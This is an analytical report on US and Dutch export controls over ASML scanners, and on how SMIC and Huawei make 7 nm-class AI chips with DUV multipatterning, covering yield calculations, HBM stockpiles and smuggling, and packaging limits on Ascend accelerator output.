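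The effects of a licence requirement would depend heavily on what officials approve. They might allow safety repairs and replacement lasers but refuse software that improves overlay, which would let production of older chips continue while slowly reducing the output of advanced ones. They might also approve nearly everything. The Dutch government would have some influence over this, since the United States could leave licensing to the Dutch if they adopted equivalent controls.

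### The dispute over a full ban

Supporters of the act argue that continued sales are eroding the American lead. Fedasiuk and Torres are nearly sure that China's DUV machines can make millions of advanced logic dies in 2026 for Huawei's AI accelerators. They want limits on new purchases and upgrades. But if their estimate is right, it supports restricting service more strongly than stopping sales, because those dies will come from machines already in China.

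A ban on sales, including sales of machines for making older chips, would mainly limit how far China can expand later. If SMIC received an NXT:1980i for a 28 nm line, it could move a better scanner from that line to 7 nm production without breaking the new machine's terms of sale. Officials can check how the new machine is used, but the added 7 nm capacity would be elsewhere in the company.

Critics reply that a complete ban would give Chinese toolmakers the customers and urgency they have lacked. Peter Wennink, who led ASML until 2024, often warned that China would build its own machines if it could not buy them. The experience of Chinese etching companies after 2022 supports him. So does the timing of Aishengna, which the state set up five months after the Dutch government announced its first immersion controls and a month before they took effect.

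CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before export controls, but two decades of state support for SMEE had not persuaded fabs to stop buying from ASML. After the controls tightened, China's third chip fund gave priority to equipment, and SMIC began testing a domestic immersion scanner. The controls seem to have mattered most by making fabs more willing to try domestic machines.

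Even without a full ban, the threat of losing ASML was enough to make Chinese fabs help domestic toolmakers. The partial rules since 2023 may therefore have been a poor compromise for the United States, because they created that threat while leaving the fabs enough imported machines to keep expanding in the meantime. A complete ban would take away the imports, and it would add less to China's motivation to develop its own tools than its critics suggest, since much of that motivation already exists.

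China could not replace those imports quickly. If it buys a fifth of ASML's immersion machines, in line with its share of ASML's revenue, it gets about 26 a year. The real number is probably higher, because China buys none of the EUV machines that bring in much of ASML's revenue. Aishengna plans to build about 20 scanners in 2027, and they are likely to be slower and less accurate than ASML's. Even if they all worked, they would be fewer than the machines China now imports in a year.

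The act could also slow Aishengna directly. The June amendment treats any Chinese maker of chip equipment as a restricted facility and requires officials to consider controls on components such as lasers, optics and deep-ultraviolet light sources. Aishengna reportedly still gets some critical parts from Japan. If Japan adopted the controls or the United States enforced them, Chinese fabs would want more domestic scanners while those scanners became harder to build. Wennink's warning would then apply to the parts as well, and China would have to develop its own lasers and lenses sooner. The controls would probably hold back production for several years and make the industry more independent afterwards.

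Apart from a fixed list of categories, the amendment covers a machine only if no hostile country makes a comparable one in high volume. If China began to do so, that could remove the legal reason for controlling some foreign equipment. Toolmakers outside China would therefore have an interest in arguing that Chinese machines were already good enough.

The Dutch government objects mostly to the US deciding what ASML can export. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the government called the act's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has since called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, given the agreements already in place, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). His trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to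 Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also says allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. None of these objections is a defence of selling China more scanners, and the Netherlands could in principle adopt similar controls itself.

ASML declined to comment to Reuters when the bill was scaled back. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the company's sales at risk at up to $9 billion, while the investment research firm Morningstar estimated €5 billion to €7 billion, or 15 to 21% of ASML's 2025 sales. Morningstar also thought ASML could redirect most of these sales to other customers. If so, ASML would lose much less than these figures, and chipmakers elsewhere would receive scanners that might otherwise have gone to China.

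Beijing also opposes the act, and in July it denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China is also trying to depend less on those supply chains by pressing new fabs to buy about half of their equipment at home. The two positions are consistent if Beijing wants to stop using ASML's machines eventually but needs them until its own are ready.

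## Making advanced chips without EUV

An immersion scanner can print lines that repeat every 76 nm at best, but the finest wires in SMIC's latest chips repeat every 32.5 nm. SMIC makes these finer wires by multipatterning. The method works well enough that SMIC sells phone chips as dense as those from TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. But it takes more machine time and ruins more chips, and the losses rise steeply with die size.

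### How multipatterning works

The simplest method prints every second line in one exposure and the rest in another. Between exposures, the chipmaker etches the first set into a hard film under the resist and coats the wafer with fresh resist. Lines 76 nm apart in each exposure end up 38 nm apart on the wafer, but any misalignment between the two exposures makes the gaps uneven.

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this problem by printing the lines in a single exposure and doubling them afterwards:

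1. The scanner prints temporary bars, called mandrels, at twice the spacing of the final lines.
2. A deposition machine covers the mandrels with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from all the flat surfaces, so that it remains only on the sides of the mandrels.
4. A further etch removes the mandrels. Each one leaves behind two thin walls of film, called spacers.
5. The chipmaker uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer below.

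The film's thickness sets the width of the spacers, and a deposition machine can control thickness more accurately than a scanner can align two exposures. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the cycle, using the first spacers as mandrels for a second set. It turns each printed bar into four lines, so in principle an immersion scanner could produce lines 19 nm apart.

Spacers make long parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines with breaks in them. The chipmaker creates the breaks with cut masks, each of which needs its own exposure. According to a forum analysis on SemiWiki, the breaks in the two lowest wiring layers of SMIC's earlier 7 nm processes were so small and close together that each layer needed three cut masks in addition to one SADP exposure, or four exposures in total.

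### What the extra steps cost

Before EUV was ready for production, ASML estimated that a 7 nm chip would need 34 lithography steps with immersion multipatterning and 9 with EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*. These counts presumably cover only the finest layers, since a whole 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 steps. Each extra exposure needs resist coating and developing, and usually more etching, cleaning and inspection. The fab therefore needs more machines for these processes too, and each wafer takes longer to finish.

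Cut masks bring back the overlay problem, because a cut has to remove part of one line without touching the lines beside it. In SMIC's newest process, the finest wires are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, which leaves gaps of about 10 nm. If the chipmaker aims the edge of a cut at the middle of a gap, the edge can miss by only about 5 nm in either direction. An overlay error of 2.5 nm uses half that margin, leaving the other half for variations in the size of the cut and the position of the wires.

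Small losses at each step also compound. If each of the 25 extra steps in ASML's estimate ruined 0.5% of the dies, together they would ruin about 12%. At 2% each, they would ruin about 40%.

### What SMIC has achieved

In 2022, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found SMIC's first 7 nm-class chip in a MinerVa bitcoin miner (*SEMICON West. SMIC’s 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*). A mining chip is an easy first product because it is small and repeats one simple circuit many times. SMIC's second version of the process, N+2, appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor in 2023. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified a third version in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max.

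The most detailed public measurements of N+3 come from SemiAnalysis's laboratory. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6. The table includes their figures for N+2, some of which are calculated from the percentage changes they report. A standard cell is the basic building block of a logic circuit.

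| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between transistor gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Distance between the finest wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Patterning of those wires | Double | Quadruple | Double |
| Million transistors per mm² | – | 113 | 108 |

SMIC's N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, although N6 uses some EUV and N+3 uses none. SMIC achieved this partly by spacing wires more closely and partly by changing the layout, such as placing electrical contacts directly above the active part of the transistor. The next wiring layers repeat every 38 and 40 nm, which is about as close as double patterning allows.

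TechInsights found that N+3 is far less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. According to Ahmad and Wagner's figures, it has about 18% fewer transistors per square millimetre than TSMC's 5 nm process.

N+3 also has finer wires than Intel's current 18A chips, whose closest wires are 36 nm apart, but 18A is far denser overall. The wire comparison covers one layer of very short wires, which Intel can space more widely because it has moved the power wiring to the back of the chip.

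According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong's group.

### Why large dies suffer most

A simple formula estimates how many dies work:

yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

If defects fall at random and a single defect ruins a die, large dies have a lower yield than small ones, even on the same wafer, because each is more likely to contain a defect.

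Huawei's Ascend 910B provides a realistic example. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports that its computing die measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or about 665 mm². Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by that figure gives 106 dies, but the round edge wastes some of the space. A common approximation subtracts the loss:

dies per wafer ≈ wafer area / die area − π × wafer diameter / √(2 × die area)

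≈ 106 − 26 = 80

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is exp(−6.65 × 0.1), or 51%, and about 41 of the 80 dies work. With 0.2 defects, the yield falls to 26% and about 21 work.

SMIC does not publish its defect density, but reports about its chips give some idea. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, assumes a 70% yield for the 137 mm² Kirin 9020, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. An earlier report put the yield of the Ascend 910B at about 20%. Tom's Hardware doubted that figure in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* because production at that yield would make no financial sense.

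The two yield figures are compatible. A 20% yield on a 665 mm² die implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and at that density the phone chip's yield would be 72%, close to Epoch's 70%. One production line could therefore have a high yield on phone chips and a very low yield on AI dies. Epoch's 70% is an assumption, however, so the match does not confirm the 20%. The financial objection is also weaker for Huawei than for most companies, because it cannot order from TSMC instead.

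A reported yield means little without the size of the die. A 20% yield would imply nearly 1.2 defects per square centimetre on the phone chip, about five times the density that the same yield would imply on the Ascend die.

The formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and leave other dies clean. Chipmakers can also switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die. CSET suggested this practice and a smaller die as two reasons why the 910B has fewer AI cores than the original Ascend 910. However, measurements show that the 910B's die is 46% larger. Photographs also appear to show only 25 cores on it, compared with 32 on the original, which makes switched-off cores a less likely explanation. The formula can also overestimate yield, because it doesn't account for dies that have no defects but run too slowly or use too much power.

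### Can N+3 make AI chips?

In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* concluded that N+3 was good enough for phones but not viable for datacentre AI chips. TechInsights expected low yields on these chips' much larger dies because of DUV's limits and because the process was new. Its analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy had already identified the tightly spaced wires as the main threat to yield, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*.

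Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) described how Chinese companies could get round the problem by making smaller dies and joining them with advanced packaging. Huawei seems to have done this already. Its 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and many of the dies used in these chips reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, which Epoch AI says SMIC makes on N+3. Epoch thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies to improve yield.

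The formula shows how much Huawei could gain. These are the good dies on one wafer at three defect densities:

| Die area | Dies per wafer | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.2 defects per cm² | 0.26 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 459 | 400 | 349 | 321 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 143 | 96 | 64 | 51 |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910B) | 80 | 41 | 21 | 14 |

At the highest of these densities, the smaller Ascend dies provide more than twice as much working silicon per wafer. But Huawei gives up some computing power in each accelerator, because two of the smaller dies have only 60% of the area of the older pair.

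TechInsights' warning therefore holds for very large dies but not for datacentre chips in general. One version of the Ascend 950 was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, at about the time of the warning. Yields may still be poor, since Huawei may accept losses that a company with access to TSMC would not.

### How many good dies one scanner can make

The yield formula can be combined with a scanner's speed:

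wafers per scanner per year = rated wafers per hour × 8,760 × share of rated output / immersion exposures per wafer

Fedasiuk and Torres give rated speeds of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for most of the immersion machines that China bought in 2024. AnandTech's *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time* also gives 275 as ASML's rating for the older NXT:1980Di. SMIC does not disclose how close it gets to these speeds. ASML's best EUV machine ran about a quarter below its rating in its best week, so 60 to 90% of the rated speed is a reasonable range for SMIC, including breakdowns and waiting time.

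The number of immersion exposures is harder to estimate. ASML's old figure of 34 is a plausible minimum. A complete 7 nm chip takes about 80 steps, which is a cautious maximum because dry scanners can print the coarser layers. The middle case below assumes 50.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated wafers per hour | 275 | 275 | 330 |
| Share of rated output | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 80 | 50 | 34 |
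| Finished wafers per scanner per year | 18,000 | 36,000 | 77,000 |
| Defects per cm² | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Good 665 mm² dies per year | 250,000 | 760,000 | 3.2 million |
| Good 400 mm² dies per year | 0.9 million | 2.3 million | 7.4 million |

The middle case agrees with Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate that about 90 machines could support several million 7 nm-class wafers a year. Both calculations use some of the same inputs, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

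Fedasiuk and Torres cite a Huawei target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026. At 665 mm² each, these would fully occupy about two scanners in the middle case and six or seven in the low case. A real production line needs more scanners, partly because fabs often send a wafer back to the same scanner for its critical layers to keep those layers aligned, which leaves other scanners waiting. But China has hundreds of imported immersion scanners, so a shortage of them is unlikely to limit its output of AI dies today. Yield, other equipment and other products competing for capacity are more likely to limit the output of logic dies.

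For the 665 mm² die, defect density matters most. Going from its worst value to its best nearly triples the number of good dies. The same change in the number of exposures multiplies the good dies by 2.4, in the share of rated output by 1.5, and in the rated speed by 1.2. For the 400 mm² die, the number of exposures matters more, because defect density changes the result by a factor of only 1.9. TechInsights says in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* that it has reconstructed the complete set of masks for N+3. A public count of those masks would greatly narrow the estimate.

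The same calculation can help judge a domestic scanner. If it ran at half the speed of an ASML machine, it would make half as many good dies. If its poor overlay doubled defects from 0.2 to 0.4 per square centimetre, the number of good 665 mm² dies per wafer would fall from 21 to about 6. SMIC could make up for slow scanners by installing more of them, but extra machines would not raise the yield.

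### Cost and energy compared with EUV

Multipatterning does not necessarily raise scanner costs. At the best current speeds, ASML's 34 immersion steps take about 6.2 minutes per wafer and its 9 EUV steps take 2.3 minutes. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate a smaller difference, with Chinese fabs using 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. Their figures also imply an immersion machine costs roughly $55 million to $80 million. If an EUV machine costs $200 million, near the lower end of their range, its higher price roughly cancels out the time it saves. Most of the extra cost must therefore come from additional masks, etching and deposition, and from failed dies.

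Published comparisons of total cost vary widely. Fedasiuk and Torres say SMIC's 5 nm process would cost 40 to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. In a press report copied on SemiWiki, the expected price was about 50% higher and the expected yield around 30%. Engineers cited by Asia Times said 5 nm chips made with DUV could cost several times as much as those made with EUV.

These estimates may measure different things. If a wafer costs 50% more and its yield is 20% instead of, say, 60%, each working die costs 4.5 times as much. The estimates are also for a 5 nm process. SMIC's closest process, N+3, is less dense, so it should cost less than they suggest, but by an unknown amount.

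The energy used to make a chip should be counted separately from the energy used to run it. TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025) summarises a CNAS report that calls the DUV route more energy-intensive, though it adds that China is building new energy capacity about ten times as fast as the United States. An EUV scanner uses far more electricity than an immersion scanner, so the extra energy in a DUV fab comes from the other steps and from wasted wafers. If only a third of the dies on a wafer work, the energy used per working die is three times what it would be if they all worked. SMIC has not published energy figures for N+3 that would allow a direct comparison.

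The energy the chip uses when running is easier to measure. Ahmad and Wagner report that the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 W, while a low-power Apple core does 20% more integer work on 1 W. That is over five times as much work per watt, but a core designed for efficiency has an advantage over one designed for speed. A fairer comparison is with the fast core in Apple's M1 of 2020, which TSMC made at 5 nm with EUV. It is 57% faster than Huawei's at similar power. Part of this gap comes from Apple's design rather than the manufacturing process. An AI accelerator runs day and night for years, so even a modest difference in efficiency adds up to a lot of electricity.

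### How much further DUV can go

SMIC could still make denser chips without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible N+4 process with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, which would match TSMC's 5 nm. To fit the smaller cells, SMIC would have to reduce the spacing of another wiring layer from 40 nm to about 35 nm. That is too fine for double patterning, so the layer would need quadruple patterning, which has more steps and a smaller margin for error. A later N+5 process could reach about 164 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, as Intel has done, but it would cost much more than using EUV.

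Experts cited in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) think further DUV advances are unlikely to be economically viable. This is a weaker obstacle in China than elsewhere, because the state is willing to pay for chips the country cannot import. But it probably means each new process will take money and fab capacity away from making more chips on the existing one.

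Huawei is also trying to fit more transistors into the same space without shrinking them. Its LogicFolding technique splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face. According to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026), the first phone processor to use the technique fully is the Kirin 9050 Pro in the Mate 90 Pro Max, which launched in October 2026. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) describes a teardown that confirms the stacked design. Huawei reports that folding raises density by 54% and cuts power by 41%, but the density figure is the number of transistors in both layers divided by the area of one layer.

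Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both dies have to work. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone dies are good, about half of two-die stacks will work, before counting bonding failures. For 800 mm² dies with the same defect density, only about 1% of stacks would work. Testing dies before bonding could avoid some of this waste. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its Ascend accelerators until 2030.

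## How many AI chips China can finish

China's imported scanners can print more AI dies than Huawei plans to use, but since about the end of 2025 high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been scarcer than logic dies. Huawei still seems to have made more accelerators in 2026 than in 2025, partly by using up foreign memory it bought before US export controls took effect.

### How the scarcest part sets the total

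Whichever of logic dies, HBM and packaging runs out first sets the number of accelerators a company can finish:

accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of:
(a) good logic dies / dies per accelerator
(b) HBM stacks / stacks per accelerator
(c) packages that the plants can assemble

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The table shows a hypothetical company that makes chips to the same design and loses none in packaging.

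| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good logic dies | 1 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| HBM stacks | 8 million | 2.4 million | 12 million |
| Packages the plants can assemble | 800,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Accelerators finished | 500,000 | 300,000 | 1 million |
| Scarcest supply | Logic | Memory | Packaging |

In the second year the company has four times as many dies as in the first but makes fewer accelerators. Huawei went through a similar change. In 2024 SMIC was struggling to make Ascend dies, but Chinese companies could still buy Korean HBM. By 2026 SMIC was making far more dies, but Chinese companies could no longer legally buy foreign HBM.

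### Dies, packages and the TSMC stockpile

Reports about Huawei's output often mix up dies, packages and systems. An Ascend 910B package has one logic die, while a 910C package has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of the 910C packages, so it contains 768 logic dies and 3,072 HBM stacks.

Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Each 910C uses two dies, so the 910Cs would take 1.2 million of them, and Huawei would finish well under 1.6 million chips.

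Many of Huawei's earlier dies came from TSMC, which made them for an intermediary called Sophgo, apparently without knowing they were for Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, puts the number at more than 2.9 million. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* converts this total into 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. Huawei could have made 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs if it had used all the dies for them.

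SemiAnalysis had earlier thought TSMC's share was small. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, October 2024) described the TSMC dies as "relatively low volume" compared with SMIC's production of the 910B.

The later figure means TSMC could have supplied every Ascend made in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If each 910C had two dies and every other unit had one, these units contained about 2 million dies. Even if packaging ruined a fifth of the dies, Huawei needed only about 2.5 million. SMIC made some of them, but AEI also says that most of the 2025 accelerators used stockpiled TSMC dies. Output in those two years is therefore poor evidence of how many AI dies SMIC can make.

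### How many advanced wafers China makes

Estimates of China's 7 nm production differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's sources, who said China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 wafers in February 2026, presumably per month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Some also mentioned a target of adding another 500,000 by 2030.

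Nikkei's figure is for output and SemiAnalysis's is for capacity, which a new line takes time to reach, so this may explain part of the difference. For it to explain all of the difference, SMIC would have to be using less than half of its capacity. That seems unlikely, because *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for it. At least one of the estimates is probably wrong by a wide margin.

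Expansion plans are similarly uncertain. TrendForce (2025) cites a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, whereas SemiAnalysis expected it to grow by a third. The same report said a fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of 2025 and two more would follow in 2026. At full output, the three could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did in 2025. Hua Hong would add less, with several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

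SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei owns and runs the dedicated fabs. Huawei's network of chip companies has been buying equipment on a large scale, with foreign purchases that SemiAnalysis estimated at $7.3 billion in 2024, enough to make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. But equipment purchases are only an early sign of capacity, and a new fab would still have to reach a usable yield.

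### Whether phones leave enough wafers for AI

Even the lowest estimate of wafer output seems enough for Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950-series accelerators in 2026, each with two 400 mm² dies. At the defect densities used earlier, SMIC gets 51 to 64 good dies of this size from a wafer. If a fifth of packages fail, Huawei needs 3,500 to 4,400 wafers a month, or about a fifth of Nikkei's figure of 20,000.

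Patel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though one of their figures must be a mistake. They say 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies per month. That many wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies of the older 665 mm² size, even if every die worked. The claim makes sense if they meant millions per year.

Phone chips take up capacity on the same production lines. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and every 10 million with a processor the size of the Kirin 9020 would use about 2,500 wafers a month. In 2025 SemiAnalysis thought phone chips made better business sense for SMIC because the small dies had much higher yields. Rising accelerator prices have weakened that argument. A wafer of Ascend 950 dies is enough for about 26 finished accelerators, which would sell for roughly 2 million yuan ($300,000) at the price of the cheaper version. The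 same wafer would yield about 350 phone processors, so Huawei would have to bring in nearly 6,000 yuan ($880) per phone to match that revenue.

Huawei could move wafers from phones to AI if it had enough memory for the extra dies. SemiAnalysis argues that China would lose little, because Xiaomi and Oppo can still have phone chips made at TSMC. Huawei would lose much more, since it cannot order from TSMC and would have fewer phones to sell.

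Other designers may still be short of logic dies. A company with a supply of memory but no priority at SMIC would be limited by wafers, even in a year when HBM limited Huawei. Pan and Baptista (2026) report in *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* that SMIC still described demand as strong in November.

### How HBM is built

HBM is fast because thousands of short wires connect it to the logic die. Ordinary memory sits further away on a circuit board and has far fewer connections. To fit enough memory into the small space beside the logic die, the manufacturer stacks DRAM dies on top of each other:

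1. A memory maker produces wafers of DRAM. CXMT prints the finest layers by multipatterning.
2. An etching machine cuts deep, narrow holes into the silicon, and a deposition machine lines them and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals and power up and down the finished stack.
3. The manufacturer glues the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper.
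4. After cutting the wafer into dies, it stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die and joins them with tiny solder bumps.
5. A packaging plant places the finished stacks and the logic dies on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring that connects them.

One bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so taller stacks fail more often. If each layer has a 98% chance of being good and bonding correctly, 85% of eight-layer stacks will work. At 95% per layer, 66% of eight-layer stacks and 54% of twelve-layer stacks will work. The thin dies can also crack or warp, and those in the middle of the stack are hard to cool.

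US controls cover the deposition tools that fill the vias and some of the etching tools. CXMT prepared for this by stockpiling several years' worth of equipment in 2024. Patel and colleagues noted in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy advanced tools for making the vias from Japanese suppliers. The controls cover the newest bonding machines too, but SemiAnalysis thinks older ones can do the job more slowly at little extra cost.

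### Foreign memory: the stockpile and the smugglers

On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on HBM exports to China and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Patel and colleagues put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Much of this stockpile was HBM2E, the generation before HBM3. The rush to buy it suggests that the controls covered HBM2E, although Patel and colleagues describe them as covering memory "more advanced than HBM2E".

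Thirteen million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

- Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- In late 2024 and 2025, it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. These contained 6.1 million stacks.
- A fifth of packages failed, so Huawei used about 7.6 million stacks to make them.
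- The remaining 2.8 million stacks could support another 280,000 910Cs after similar losses.

Epoch adds another 150,000 910Cs because memory smuggled in during 2025 would have let Huawei save some of its stockpile. This brings the estimate for 2026 to 430,000 910Cs, which would use up the stockpile. If Huawei's share of the original purchase was 70% instead of 80%, the stockpile would have supported only about 150,000 910Cs in 2026, before adding those made possible by smuggling.

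HBM smuggling has continued. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on one route. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a chip package is restricted depends on its processor. Smugglers therefore design a processor too weak to be restricted and have a packaging firm outside mainland China attach Samsung or SK Hynix memory to it. Couriers carry the packages in from Hong Kong, and workshops heat them to remove the memory. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp on the way. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and does not estimate how much memory is smuggled this way.

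Epoch estimates that smuggled memory could support 80,000 Ascends in 2026, but describes its smuggling estimate as highly speculative. It looked at unusual increases in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and assumed that smuggled HBM cost $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24 GB stack. That fits what a Shenzhen broker told The Information about 2025, when an HBM3E unit, presumably one stack, cost several hundred dollars. A year later, the broker said, the price was about $4,000. If the distributors have also raised their prices, the same revenue would represent much less memory.

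### CXMT and Huawei's own memory

CXMT is China's best hope of replacing Korean HBM, but it is behind schedule. In October 2025 DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026. Analysts put CXMT three to four years behind the leaders. Mujtaba reports in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that the company then ran into development problems and delayed HBM3 to the second half of 2026.

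SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, or about 9% of its DRAM capacity, up from 5,000 a year earlier. The increase will add little to Huawei's 2026 output. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator, so wafers started after July would go into accelerators finished in 2027. Epoch estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend accelerators in 2026.

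Even this estimate may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. "Volume" is a loose term, but 240,000 accelerators with four stacks each would need nearly a million working stacks, plus extra to cover packaging losses.

Huawei has announced two types of own-brand memory for the Ascend 950 series, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. It has not disclosed where or how it has them made, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

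HiBL 1.0, the memory in Huawei's 950PR, is probably not HBM in the usual sense. Epoch AI thinks it resembles LPDDR, a slower type of memory common in phones, which CXMT already makes in large amounts. In a picture said to show the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. It can deliver 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the older 910C's memory. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, in which a model processes the user's text, because this stage depends less on fast memory. Huawei plans to use its scarce HBM in the 950DT, whose memory delivers 4 terabytes a second.

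The price gap between the 950PR and the 950DT, which share the same logic die, shows how scarce HBM is. In September 2026 Reuters reported prices above 80,000 yuan for a 950PR card and 250,000 yuan ($37,000) for a 950DT. Four HBM stacks at the Shenzhen broker's price would account for $16,000 of the roughly $25,000 difference. The 950PR also cost about a third more than at the start of the year, so other parts were in short supply too. Its own memory or SMIC's wafers may have become more expensive.

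In late November TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that Huawei would present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean companies' current products. More connections in the same area could make the memory faster, but the design will not ease the shortage until a factory can make it with an acceptable yield.

### Packaging

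China is stronger in packaging than in HBM. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to make through-silicon vias and stack memory, so CXMT does not have to do all of this work itself.

AI chips are harder to package than most of what these firms have assembled. Notebookcheck describes the 910C as "somewhat shoddily packaged" and prone to heat problems. Each 910C that fails in packaging can waste two good dies and eight HBM stacks. If Huawei raised its packaging yield from the 80% that Epoch AI assumes to 90%, it could finish 12.5% more accelerators with the same memory.

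Packaging may have been the main limit in 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC alone made enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, far more than the 805,000 units Huawei shipped. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to a lack of HBM. But if Epoch is right about the stockpile, Huawei ended the year with more than a quarter of its HBM unused. Huawei may have been saving it for 2026, or its packaging plants may not have been able to work any faster. There are no public figures for the plants' capacity.

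Packaging will become more important as Huawei puts more silicon into each accelerator. Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two Ascend generations. SMIC's improvements can provide only a small part of that, so most of it will have to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Larger packages have more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more silicon and memory.

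### Estimates of Ascend output

Estimates for 2025 mostly agree on about 800,000 units, but those for 2026 range from 250,000 to 1.5 million.

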